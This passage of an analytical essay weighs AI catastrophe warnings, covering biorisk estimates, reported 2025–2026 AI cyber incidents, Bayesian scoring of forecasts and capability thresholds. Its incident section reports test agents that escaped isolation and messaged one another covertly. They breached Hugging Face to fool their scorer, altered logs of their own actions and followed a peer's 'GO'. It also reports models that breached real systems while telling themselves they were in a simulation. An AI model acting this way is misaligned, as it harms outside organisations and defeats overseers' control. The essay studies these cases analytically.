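or roughly one every 170 years. Righetti then supposed that AI raised the share of capable people to 11% and made each of them twice as likely to try. The group would now include 2.2 million capable people, with 0.132 expected attempts a year, or one about every eight years.

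Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic, which included all three groups and allowed for failed attempts, rose from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. This agreement is only weak support for Righetti's estimate, because the reviewers were responding to Righetti's model and had seen the same evidence. Righetti's range for the 1.0% figure was 0.15% to 13%, which is much wider than the gap between Righetti's estimate and the reviewers'.

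The higher figure also depends on two conditions that researchers can test. AI would have to enable an extra 10% of people with science or technical degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and it would have to help people write attack plans that specialists consider satisfactory. Neither condition had been met in the published evidence. Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models found no such increase, even on an easier virus, and none of the plans in RAND's experiment with 2023 models was satisfactory. RAND's result is a poor guide to today's models because planning is mostly written work, where AI has improved most.

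R is the weakest number in the calculation. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons in a database of 209,706 attacks over 50 years, or about one in 5,800. They killed an average of 0.25 people each. Such attacks have been rare and mostly unsuccessful, but the data don't show why. Perhaps hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, in which case giving more people the ability would add little risk. Or perhaps some people wanted to but gave up because they lacked the skill, and AI would remove that obstacle. Laboratory trials can't distinguish between these explanations.

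Safeguards could reduce the risk without anyone having to settle that question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert thought that AI able to help half of non-experts make influenza would raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.25%, and that two measures together would bring it back to 0.4%. They would therefore remove

(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 0.89

or about 89% of the increase. One measure would require companies to keep their most capable models' parameters private and make the models harder to trick into giving dangerous help. The other would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders. Because the 0.4% assumes both measures, it doesn't show what either would achieve alone.

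Screening orders works against someone who gets advice from any source, including a model with no safeguards. RAND has since proposed a wider set of defences. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports nine measures, including protecting sensitive biological data and software, restricting access to materials and improving preparedness for outbreaks. RAND regards preparedness partly as a deterrent, since an attack that is likely to fail is less attractive. Deterrence should work better against someone with a political aim than against someone who simply wants to kill as many people as possible.

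The experts' estimate for safeguards is also conditional on governments and companies adopting the measures. In the computer study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. Much of that information also has legitimate uses, and companies may have allowed it deliberately. But the 0.4% figure applies only if protection is stricter than what most of those participants encountered in 2025.

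## Checking later harms from cyberattacks and loss of control

No one has reported an epidemic started with AI's help, so in biology there is no actual harm to compare with the warnings. But AI models have taken part in real computer break-ins since 2025, and some of the companies involved, including one victim, have published detailed accounts. These accounts make it possible to check the claim about GPT-4's successors against events as well as test scores.

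In 2023, some people feared that one of GPT-4's successors would help a small group attack banks or critical infrastructure, or that developers would be unable to stop a model that acted against their wishes. GPT-4 was poor at exploiting software flaws, and it failed ARC's test of whether it could spread to new machines. News about later models often doesn't distinguish between what a model could do, what someone tried to do with it, and what damage followed. The differences matter because a model can find a serious weakness in a test without hurting anyone, and many real attacks fail.

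### Hackers who used Claude

The best-known case of misuse is a spying operation that Anthropic detected and disclosed in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), they targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and the AI did 80 to 90% of the work of breaking in. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Qasim (2025) reports in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the attackers got into only a few of the organisations.

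Claude had therefore shown it could carry out most of an intrusion against real targets, and the actual harm was a few successful break-ins. Anthropic could see what the hackers asked Claude to do, so it was in a good position to judge how much of the work Claude did. But the estimate of how much was automated and the attribution to China both come from Anthropic, which sells Claude.

AI's contribution is harder to determine. State hackers broke into companies long before language models existed, and Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the 30 targets this group would have breached without Claude. AI most likely helped by saving labour and letting the group attack more targets at once. Saving labour would help a small criminal gang more than a government that already employs skilled hackers, so the case only indirectly supports the fear that AI would empower small groups.

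Other hackers have tried the same thing since. Malpedia, a German catalogue of research on hacking, tags Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse with codes for 37 groups, but the codes don't show what each group did or whether it succeeded.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company considered this general-purpose model so good at security research that software makers needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to Project Glasswing, a consortium that includes Amazon Web Services, so that its members could strengthen existing software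 first. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the model's 244-page system card was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling.

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos resembles OpenAI's treatment of GPT-2, but it had much stronger evidence behind it. In 2019 OpenAI feared abuses that nobody had yet seen, while in 2026 Anthropic had a long list of flaws in software that billions of people use. Finding the flaws harmed nobody, and fixing them made the software safer. VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* relays a Bloomberg report that, despite the restriction, a small group of outsiders gained access to the model through a contractor, starting on the day of the announcement. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating.

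### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. It wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were models it had been testing for hacking ability. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and a more capable model built only for research. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and tried to isolate the test environment from the internet, but the models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 9 and 13 July.

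OpenAI explained in August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the trouble had begun during training in May. Agents (copies of a model that each work through a task using software tools) started leaving messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Some also reached the internet. An internal team noticed both problems late that month, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how serious the problems were. OpenAI repaired the affected system, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online.

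METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, later counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had at first seemed to be stealing answers to their test, but they had already worked out how to produce those answers. OpenAI added that its scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to get round, so the attack did not improve their scores.

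Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and withdrew. Another noted that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents adopted goals from one another too readily.

The agents did little damage compared with the access they gained. They obtained administrator-level control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers, along with many of the company's credentials. But *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. They also read some records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it distributes to the public. The agents also got into four accounts on other services and copied some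 private test data into a public dataset. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud systems was only a simulation.

Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and OpenAI paused some of its training. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, treats the breach as direct harm to property.

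The evidence for the attack itself is unusually good. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account. METR and Redwood read about 1,300 transcripts, and their investigators spent six days at OpenAI, as Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*. But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the week of 7 to 13 July, so the account of what went wrong in May and June relies much more on OpenAI's own statements.

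### What the sceptics disputed

In *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story*, the computer scientist John Thickstun urged readers to distrust OpenAI's version. He recalled the company's warnings about GPT-2 and argued that when OpenAI says how dangerous its AI is, investors hear how powerful it is. This is a good reason to discount OpenAI's use of words such as "unprecedented", but it casts little doubt on the break-in itself. Hugging Face had detected the break-in, disclosed it publicly and reported it to law enforcement before learning that OpenAI was responsible.

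Other critics accepted the facts but objected to the word "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, says that the agent did what it was asked and simply cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Neither thinks the models had developed a malicious purpose. The traditional argument about loss of control does not require one, because it concerns systems that pursue a goal by means their makers did not want. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* similarly argues that whether AI can have intentions hardly matters to a company whose data it is taking.

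In the same Scientific American article, Stephen Casper, an assistant professor at Harvard, makes the more damaging criticism that OpenAI's tests appear to have been poorly isolated and monitored. OpenAI's own findings support this. The monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and the instructions and software that surround its public product cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI used neither kind of protection in this test. The incident therefore shows what these models can do when they are largely unmonitored, and it is a poor guide to how they behave in ordinary use.

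### More break-ins during tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup left a connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude published malicious software that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

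The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that they were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its action would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The newest, a research model, stopped. Anthropic thought this might mean that more advanced models behave better, but acknowledged that three uncontrolled cases could not show this. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against any such simple rule, since one of OpenAI's most capable models led it.

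Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That description is fair for the runs in which Claude had good reason to think everything was simulated, but less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had a similar problem that July. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the institute's conclusion that the attempts failed and that, to the best of its knowledge, no real-world harm resulted. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in September OpenAI confirmed another incident, which involved a German wiki.

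These figures can't show how often models misbehave. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while 10 out of 122 is about one in 12. The tests and models were different, and it is unclear how many of Anthropic's runs had a working internet connection. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect containment to get harder and warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

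### The tally to December 2026

| Case | Ability shown | Harm attempted | Actual harm | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Doing most of the work of a break-in | Spying on about 30 organisations | A small number breached | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview's search for flaws, 2026 | Finding thousands of serious flaws | None | None | Anthropic |
| Outsiders' reported access to Mythos Preview, 2026 | None by the model | Not known | A restricted model reached without permission | Bloomberg reported it, and Anthropic was investigating |
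| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Escaping a test and breaching a company | Breaking into Hugging Face to fool a scorer | Data and credentials taken, servers rebuilt | Hugging Face and OpenAI, with outside investigators |
| Claude in tests, 2026 | Breaching real systems, mostly by simple means | Attacks on targets that Claude often took for simulations | Unauthorised access in four incidents | Anthropic, which arranged a review by METR |
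| AISI's tests, 2026 | Acting on the live internet without permission | 19 actions against real people and organisations | None known | AISI |

This list probably omits small incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact about its July findings had not noticed the intrusions, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had breached Hugging Face. Criminals who use AI successfully have no reason to announce it. A catastrophe would be much harder to miss, although investigators might not recognise AI's part in it.

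AI has not caused a catastrophe to date. No event has killed large numbers of people because of AI, and nobody has reported an AI-run attack that disabled a country's banks or power supply, or a model that copied itself to outside machines and kept running beyond its makers' control. Anthropic found that Claude had not tried to copy itself to outside machines in any of the three incidents it reported in July. OpenAI and AISI could still shut their tests down when they discovered what their agents were doing.

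### Were the warnings early, or wrong?

The Associated Press called the Hugging Face attack a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned of an existential threat. Cal Newport, a sceptical computer scientist, cites the phrase as an example of alarming coverage. On the AP's reading, the 2023 warnings about GPT-4's successors were early but broadly right. The alternative reading is that models have become vastly more capable without causing the kind of harm people predicted, so the link between capability and catastrophe must be weaker than they thought.

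ARC's test of GPT-4 is a good comparison for loss of control. In 2023 ARC told the model to gain power, gave it money and a server, and corrected some of its mistakes, but the model still failed. In 2026 OpenAI's agents obtained outside computing power, collected credentials and altered records of their own actions, though nobody had told them to. During one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money to pay for a phone number. As late as 2024, Baum had found no sign that language models could run a serious hacking operation by themselves. METR's trend in time horizons suggested that models would manage longer tasks, but it could not show that they would use this ability against an outside company.

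One premise of the argument for catastrophic loss of control is that goals are hard to specify, and OpenAI's agents provided a serious example when they attacked a company to pass a test. Another premise is that a capable system will gather resources. OpenAI found some evidence of this too, since some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access that might be useful to the group. But the argument also depends on people being unable to correct the system, and the evidence is against that premise. OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing, but it regained control once it did.

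In July 2025, Brookings judged that systems capable enough to make misspecified goals deadly were remote. Events a year later make that judgment much harder to defend, though they did not refute it, since nobody died. They are also evidence against the belief that a model can cause serious trouble only if a person directs it to.

The 2023 warnings about deliberate cyberattacks have less support. AI now has the ability, but the clearest case of misuse involved a government-backed group stealing information, which such groups did before AI. A small gang using AI to shut down a hospital network or a power grid would be much closer to what people feared. This has not happened, perhaps because companies have restricted their strongest models, defenders use AI as well, and most criminals want money rather than destruction. Only the last reason would still protect anyone if equally capable models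 became available without safeguards, which OpenAI expects soon.

How much defenders gain from AI is also in dispute. In the Hugging Face attack, the company used AI to detect the intrusion and did days of analysis in hours, although commercial models refused to examine the attack and it had to switch to an openly available Chinese one. Its defence limited the damage but came too late to keep the agents out. Albergotti took the attack as a test of whether people could use AI to fight AI, and concluded that the defence had fallen short, which seems too harsh.

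The small amount of damage is therefore only moderately reassuring. The agents had enough access to do far more harm to Hugging Face, but their narrow goal gave them no reason to, so the limited damage doesn't suggest that they lacked the ability to do worse. Hobbhahn thought OpenAI was lucky that they had hit another AI company and not ordinary people. A different task might have led them to a more fragile target, but even destroying everything on Hugging Face's servers would have been a long way from mass death.

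Some of the warnings also shouldn't be called "early". Hinton's range for AI more intelligent than people starts in 2028, and Christiano gave only a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, so neither had predicted a catastrophe by now. "Early" fits the Future of Life Institute's letter better, because the letter proposed starting the pause just above GPT-4. Developers built stronger models for three years before one broke into another company, and its actions there were far less serious than the loss of control raised in the letter.

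## Judging a warning when no disaster followed

How much a safe release counts against a warning of catastrophe depends on how likely the forecaster said catastrophe was. Some people instead count every safe release since GPT-4 as a failed prediction.

### What a safe release is worth

Suppose one forecaster gives every new frontier model a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another gives it 0.01%. The first gave a safe release a probability of 0.99 and the second gave it 0.9999. If the releases are independent, n safe ones favour the second forecaster by

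(0.9999 / 0.99)^n

Five safe releases favor the second forecaster by about 1.05 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two forecasters equally credible should now be about 51% confident in the second. It would take about 231 safe releases to reach 10 to 1. The table compares other forecasts with the same 0.01%.

| Claimed risk per release | Five safe releases count against it by | Safe releases needed for 10 to 1 |
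|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 to 1 | 3 or 4 |
| 10% | 1.7 to 1 | 22 |
| 1% | 1.05 to 1 | 231 |
| 0.1% | 1.005 to 1 | About 2,560 |

A few safe releases are strong evidence against a confident forecast of disaster, but only weak evidence against a warning that disaster had a small chance of happening. Which models count as frontier releases makes little difference, because even 50 safe releases would favor a forecast of no risk over a forecast of 1% risk per release by only 1.6 to 1.

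Surgeons face the same problem with a complication they have never seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule for more than 30 patients. If none of n patients has had the complication, the 95% upper limit on its risk is about 3/n. A surgeon would need 300 operations without the complication to bring that limit down to 1%. Five cases are too few for this rule, but the exact calculation gives a limit of about 45%, so five safe releases, taken alone, can't rule out a 40% risk per release. People had good reason to think GPT-4 was far safer than that, but their evidence came mostly from tests such as ARC's, which GPT-4 failed and a dangerous model would probably have passed.

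The Space Shuttle is a real example of such a disagreement. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger explosion, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Shuttles had made 24 safe flights before the accident. That record was less than 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', whereas the explosion was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. NASA flew 135 missions in total and lost two shuttles, so the engineers were about right.

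These calculations assume a constant risk, but most people who worry about AI think the risk rises as models improve. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a patient who wants to take an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, and the patient takes it without harm. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor's warnings were never false, because a dose that "may not be safe" can still turn out to be harmless.

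The same can happen with models. If a forecaster gives the first model a 0.01% risk and triples the figure for each new one, the fifth model has an estimated risk of 0.81% and the sixth 2.4%. Five safe releases count against this forecaster by only about 1.01 to 1.

The essay also describes someone who warns before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. There is no reason to expect that risk to rise with each election, so listeners should return to their own estimate, and quickly if the warner claimed a high probability. The drug comparison therefore helps only people who can explain why the next step is riskier than the last. People warning about AI can cite its growing abilities in hacking and biology, although sceptics dispute how much these raise the chance of catastrophe.

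*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the absence of disaster. It argues that AI has neither begun improving itself nor strategically worked against its makers in the sixty years since the idea of an intelligence explosion first appeared, and that this "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about catastrophe in the near future. Some update is reasonable, but hardly anyone expected a computer of 1975 or 2005 to do either, so most of those sixty years provide almost no evidence against such a catastrophe. The evidence has also changed since the paper came out in December 2025. OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test, and METR has found signs that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

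### How many false alarms are worth it

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that people should expect to hear many false alarms for every real wolf. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as answering a needless alarm, she reasons, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. An alarm is worth raising when

p × H > c

where p is the chance of an attack, H the harm and c the cost of the alarm. If H is 100 times c, the alarm is worth raising whenever p is above 1%. At exactly 1%, villagers can expect 99 false alarms for each real one, and they break even.

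The calculation assumes that a true alarm always saves the flock. If a true alarm works only half the time, p has to be above 2%, and the limit falls to 49 false alarms. Grace also points out that the boy in the fable lied. People now accuse someone of crying wolf for openly worrying about something that turned out fine, and she thinks this makes others afraid to mention real risks.

One reply to Grace is that the shepherd and the neighbours may weigh the harms differently. Losing the flock may be a hundred times as bad as an alarm for the shepherd, but only ten times as bad for a neighbour who has to get out of bed. If the chance of a wolf is 5%, the shepherd is right to shout, but the neighbours are also right to stay in bed. After twenty false alarms, none of the neighbours come, even if there is a wolf.

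The reply is good, but it doesn't fully apply to AI. Listeners would die in an extinction too, so they have as much to lose from one as the person warning them. They differ more in how much a response would hurt them. A six-month halt would do very little harm to a nonprofit that proposes it, but it could cost an AI company billions of dollars, and a patient waiting for a new drug might lose even more. Someone who asks only for better tests before a release can therefore justify far more false alarms than someone who asks for a halt.

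In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) uses similar reasoning to decide who has the burden of proof. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting the innocent is worse. Price thinks that because wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be the worst mistake of all, people who want to dismiss one need an exceptionally strong case.

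An obvious objection to Price's rule is that it would let anyone demand anything by describing a big enough disaster, however unlikely, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that leading scientists' estimates of AI risk are far from tiny. This is a fair answer if the risk is 5% or 10%, but it gets weaker as the number falls, and it depends on the scientists being roughly right. The rule is also much more useful for deciding whether a danger deserves investigation than for choosing which burdensome measure to take.

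Before OpenAI released GPT-5, one supporter of a pause guessed that the model had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction and considered this acceptable given AI's benefits. Another commentator worked out what that meant:

8,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 800,000 expected deaths

This figure is an average over a very small chance that everyone dies and a very large chance that nobody does. The supporter could defend the release by arguing that AI would reduce the risk from other dangers, such as pandemics, by more than 1 in 10,000. But few people would accept 800,000 deaths in exchange for a chatbot, and the calculation shows how large the benefits would have to be. Price bases a very crude limit for acceptable risk on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. A 1 in 10 million chance of extinction would mean 800 expected deaths.

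All these totals depend on the first guess. Someone else in the same discussion put GPT-5's risk at about 1%, which implies 80 million expected deaths. OpenAI released the model and no such catastrophe followed, but that outcome was only about 1.01 times as likely under the lower guess as under the 1% guess.

The total also leaves out consent. Häggström (2025), a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Häggström compares this to Sam Altman's decision whether to release GPT-5. Unlike the driver, AI companies don't ask the public before taking the risk. But the comparison favours caution, because the passenger knows the odds and gains only five minutes.

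### Warnings that cannot fail

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that works on making AI follow human intentions, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Suppose that the figure is exactly 10% and that everyone is still alive in 2036. Compared with a forecast of zero, the outcome would count against Hubinger by

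1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11

or 1.11 to 1. He could alarm people for ten years, see nothing happen and lose almost no credit. Critics are right to find this unsatisfactory. Grace accepts the problem too, and doesn't want to give alarmists an excuse for an unlimited number of alarms.

It may be unclear whether a figure like 10% is even a forecast. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears a safety warning, since almost nobody would board a plane with those odds.

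Years without a disaster can't support a warning that they couldn't refute. If Hubinger had no good reason for saying 10% in 2026, he won't have a better one in 2036 just because nothing has refuted the estimate. The estimate has to be based on arguments and tests, and listeners can reject it if those are poor.

Listeners can also judge many warnings together. If someone gives 50 unrelated dangers a 10% chance each, about five should happen. If none does, that result is nearly 200 times more likely under a forecast of zero than under the person's forecasts. Fifty warnings about AI are not independent tests, though, because they could all rest on the same mistaken theory. Listeners can learn more by asking what the person expects to see before a catastrophe, such as an AI that can run a company's research, and by when.

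### Lost credibility

In 2023, soon after the public appeals about AI risk, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the campaign might have succeeded too early. He shared the concern about extinction but thought that AI able to cause it was probably more than ten years away. He feared that by 2028 the fuss would look silly, the political leaders who had supported it would be embarrassed, and nobody would want to listen, even though the really dangerous period might be just beginning. He advised people to say clearly that they did not know when such AI would arrive, and to stay on good terms with researchers who study present harms, since events might seem to prove those researchers right.

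Grace's calculation leaves out this cost. Suppose that an alarm now would remove a 0.1% risk, but that if nothing happens, listeners become 5 percentage points less likely to act on a later warning about a 10% risk. The expected loss is

0.05 × 10% = 0.5%

which is five times the gain. On these invented figures it would be better to stay quiet. Grace would prefer listeners to stop punishing people for reasonable false alarms, and she is right that they should. A campaigner still has to deal with the listeners who exist.

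One reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh was that AI would keep doing impressive things even if the danger was decades away, so people would not feel the warnings had been foolish. He thought this plausible. Someone else objected that people who use AI every day without harm would find it harder to believe in the danger.

Both seem to have been partly right. Kevin Roose saw people discounting the warnings by late 2024, as Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared. But Axios reports that Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, and that Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed banning superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for other senators. Earlier alarms had evidently not stopped people from paying attention, though that doesn't mean people trusted the warnings. Jones (2026) complains in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that after so many alarms people can't tell whether a new one means a real catastrophe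 or a company about to sell shares.

### Alarm as advertising

According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for "fear marketing" because Anthropic was weeks away from going public. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) also treats such warnings as marketing. Serazio argues that AI companies need to justify enormous investments, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. A technology capable of that would surely seem capable of routine office work too. He accepts that the risks may be real, but thinks a warning can serve as advertising whether or not the speaker intends it.

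Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls this "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The article grants that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but adds that fear gives the companies a reason to keep building, since they can argue that less careful people will otherwise get there first. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) blames journalists for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. This criticism is fair because skill at training language models does not make someone an expert on how humanity might die out.

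Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, answer the charge in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. They argue that the motives of executives have no bearing on whether such a machine would be dangerous. That is correct, but most people can't assess the technical argument and have to decide whom to trust. For them, the useful comparison is

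P(warning, if AI is dangerous) / P(warning, if it is not)

If an executive would give the same warning in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the warning is not evidence of either danger or safety. Listeners should ignore it and look for people with less to gain from being believed. Hinton left Google to speak freely, Coxon gave up his job, and Yudkowsky was writing about the danger before any of today's leading AI companies existed. If fear were simply good marketing, one would also expect every company to use it, yet Meta's chief AI scientist spent years ridiculing such fears. None of this shows that the warnings are correct, since giving up a salary is much better evidence of sincerity than of being right.

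Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, cares more about the effect of the warnings than the motive behind them. He thinks a decade of extinction talk has made the AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time. Investment and fear did grow together, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT both attracted investment and made people worry about where AI was heading. Marcus may still be right that fear increased the investment, but nobody has measured by how much.

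Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from everyday harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants who read dramatic warnings remained just as concerned about present problems. Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to current ones, the University of Zurich reports. This is good evidence about individual readers, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it does not show how warnings affect research funding and regulators' attention, which, unlike concern, are limited.

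Marcus also thinks AI is already doing harm and could do much more, but he rejects the claim that it will kill everyone by 2030. Even a superintelligent machine that wanted to do so would need a workable method, and he has never seen anyone describe a convincing one. Yudkowsky's chess comparison partly answers this, since a weak player loses without foreseeing the winning moves. But chess is a small, closed game, and killing everyone would require success in many places against people who fight back.

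Marcus's distinction between extinction and catastrophe is useful because a claim of extinction is much harder to support. Jones mocks the extinction percentages but takes seriously the risk of AI building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure. Someone could refute Hubinger on extinction without addressing most of the danger, since an epidemic that killed 1% of humanity would also be a catastrophe.

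### When the warning works

Before the year 2000, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail when the century ended. They spent years repairing the software, and when the date passed with few serious problems, many people decided the scare had been foolish. Some still think there would have been few failures without the repairs, but the quiet outcome doesn't show whether they are right, because successful repairs would have led to the same result.

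The engineers who feared for Challenger could easily have been in the same position. Price recounts how Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets, argued for hours against launching in freezing weather. A NASA official asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. If NASA had waited for a warmer day, the flight would probably have gone well, and the delay would have seemed needless.

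A fair judgment therefore depends on what the warner expected to happen if people took precautions. For example, someone might put the chance of disaster at 10% without safeguards and 1% with them. If companies adopt the safeguards and no disaster follows, that outcome tests only the 1% forecast.

This allowance is easy to abuse, since anyone who gives a warning can claim that it prevented a disaster. It should apply only where there is evidence that the precaution stopped something. There is little for GPT-4, since laboratories did not pause and the model had done poorly in tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic has a better case with Claude Mythos Preview, because the restricted release gave software makers time to fix flaws, though nobody knows which flaws criminals would have used. The evidence for the biological safeguards of 2025 is somewhere in between. They probably blocked some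 dangerous requests, but no one has shown that any of those requests would have led to a weapon.

### A procedure for scoring a warner

1. Write down the person's own words, including the event, the probability, the deadline and any condition such as "if nobody adds safeguards". Keep extinction separate from lesser catastrophes. A call for a rule is not a forecast.
2. If there is no deadline or probability, ask for one. If the person refuses, don't count a quiet year as a miss, and don't give credit for foresight if disaster comes.
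3. Choose a rival forecast and divide the probability it gave to what has happened so far by the probability the warner gave. For a warning about 2036, use only the part of the risk that the warner expected by now.
4. Score the person's nearer predictions, which usually reveal much more. Do the same for sceptics. Marcus should lose some credit for dismissing Schmidt's forecast about AI and mathematics, just as Musk should for expecting AGI by the end of 2026.
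5. If people acted on the warning, look for evidence that their action made a difference, and use the forecast that assumed it.
6. Judge the proposed precaution separately, by what it would have cost and what a careful person could have known at the time. A test that cost a week and found nothing may have been well worth doing, even if the person who asked for it had greatly exaggerated the danger.

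## Setting a capability threshold that triggers action

The Future of Life Institute wanted the pause to begin just above GPT-4. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, instead proposed tying limits to what a model can do. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he called these rules if-then commitments. If a model gains a specified ability, its developer must delay release or further development until specified safeguards are in place. In one of his examples, the ability is guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, and the safeguards must stop ordinary users from getting that help.

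The idea appeals to people who disagree about the danger. Someone who expects such a model in thirty years gives up little by agreeing, and someone who expects it next year gets protection in time. But both have to recognise the ability when it arrives. The people writing the rule must decide what to measure, where to set the level, how much lead time to leave, what happens when a model reaches that level, and who judges whether one has.

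### What to measure

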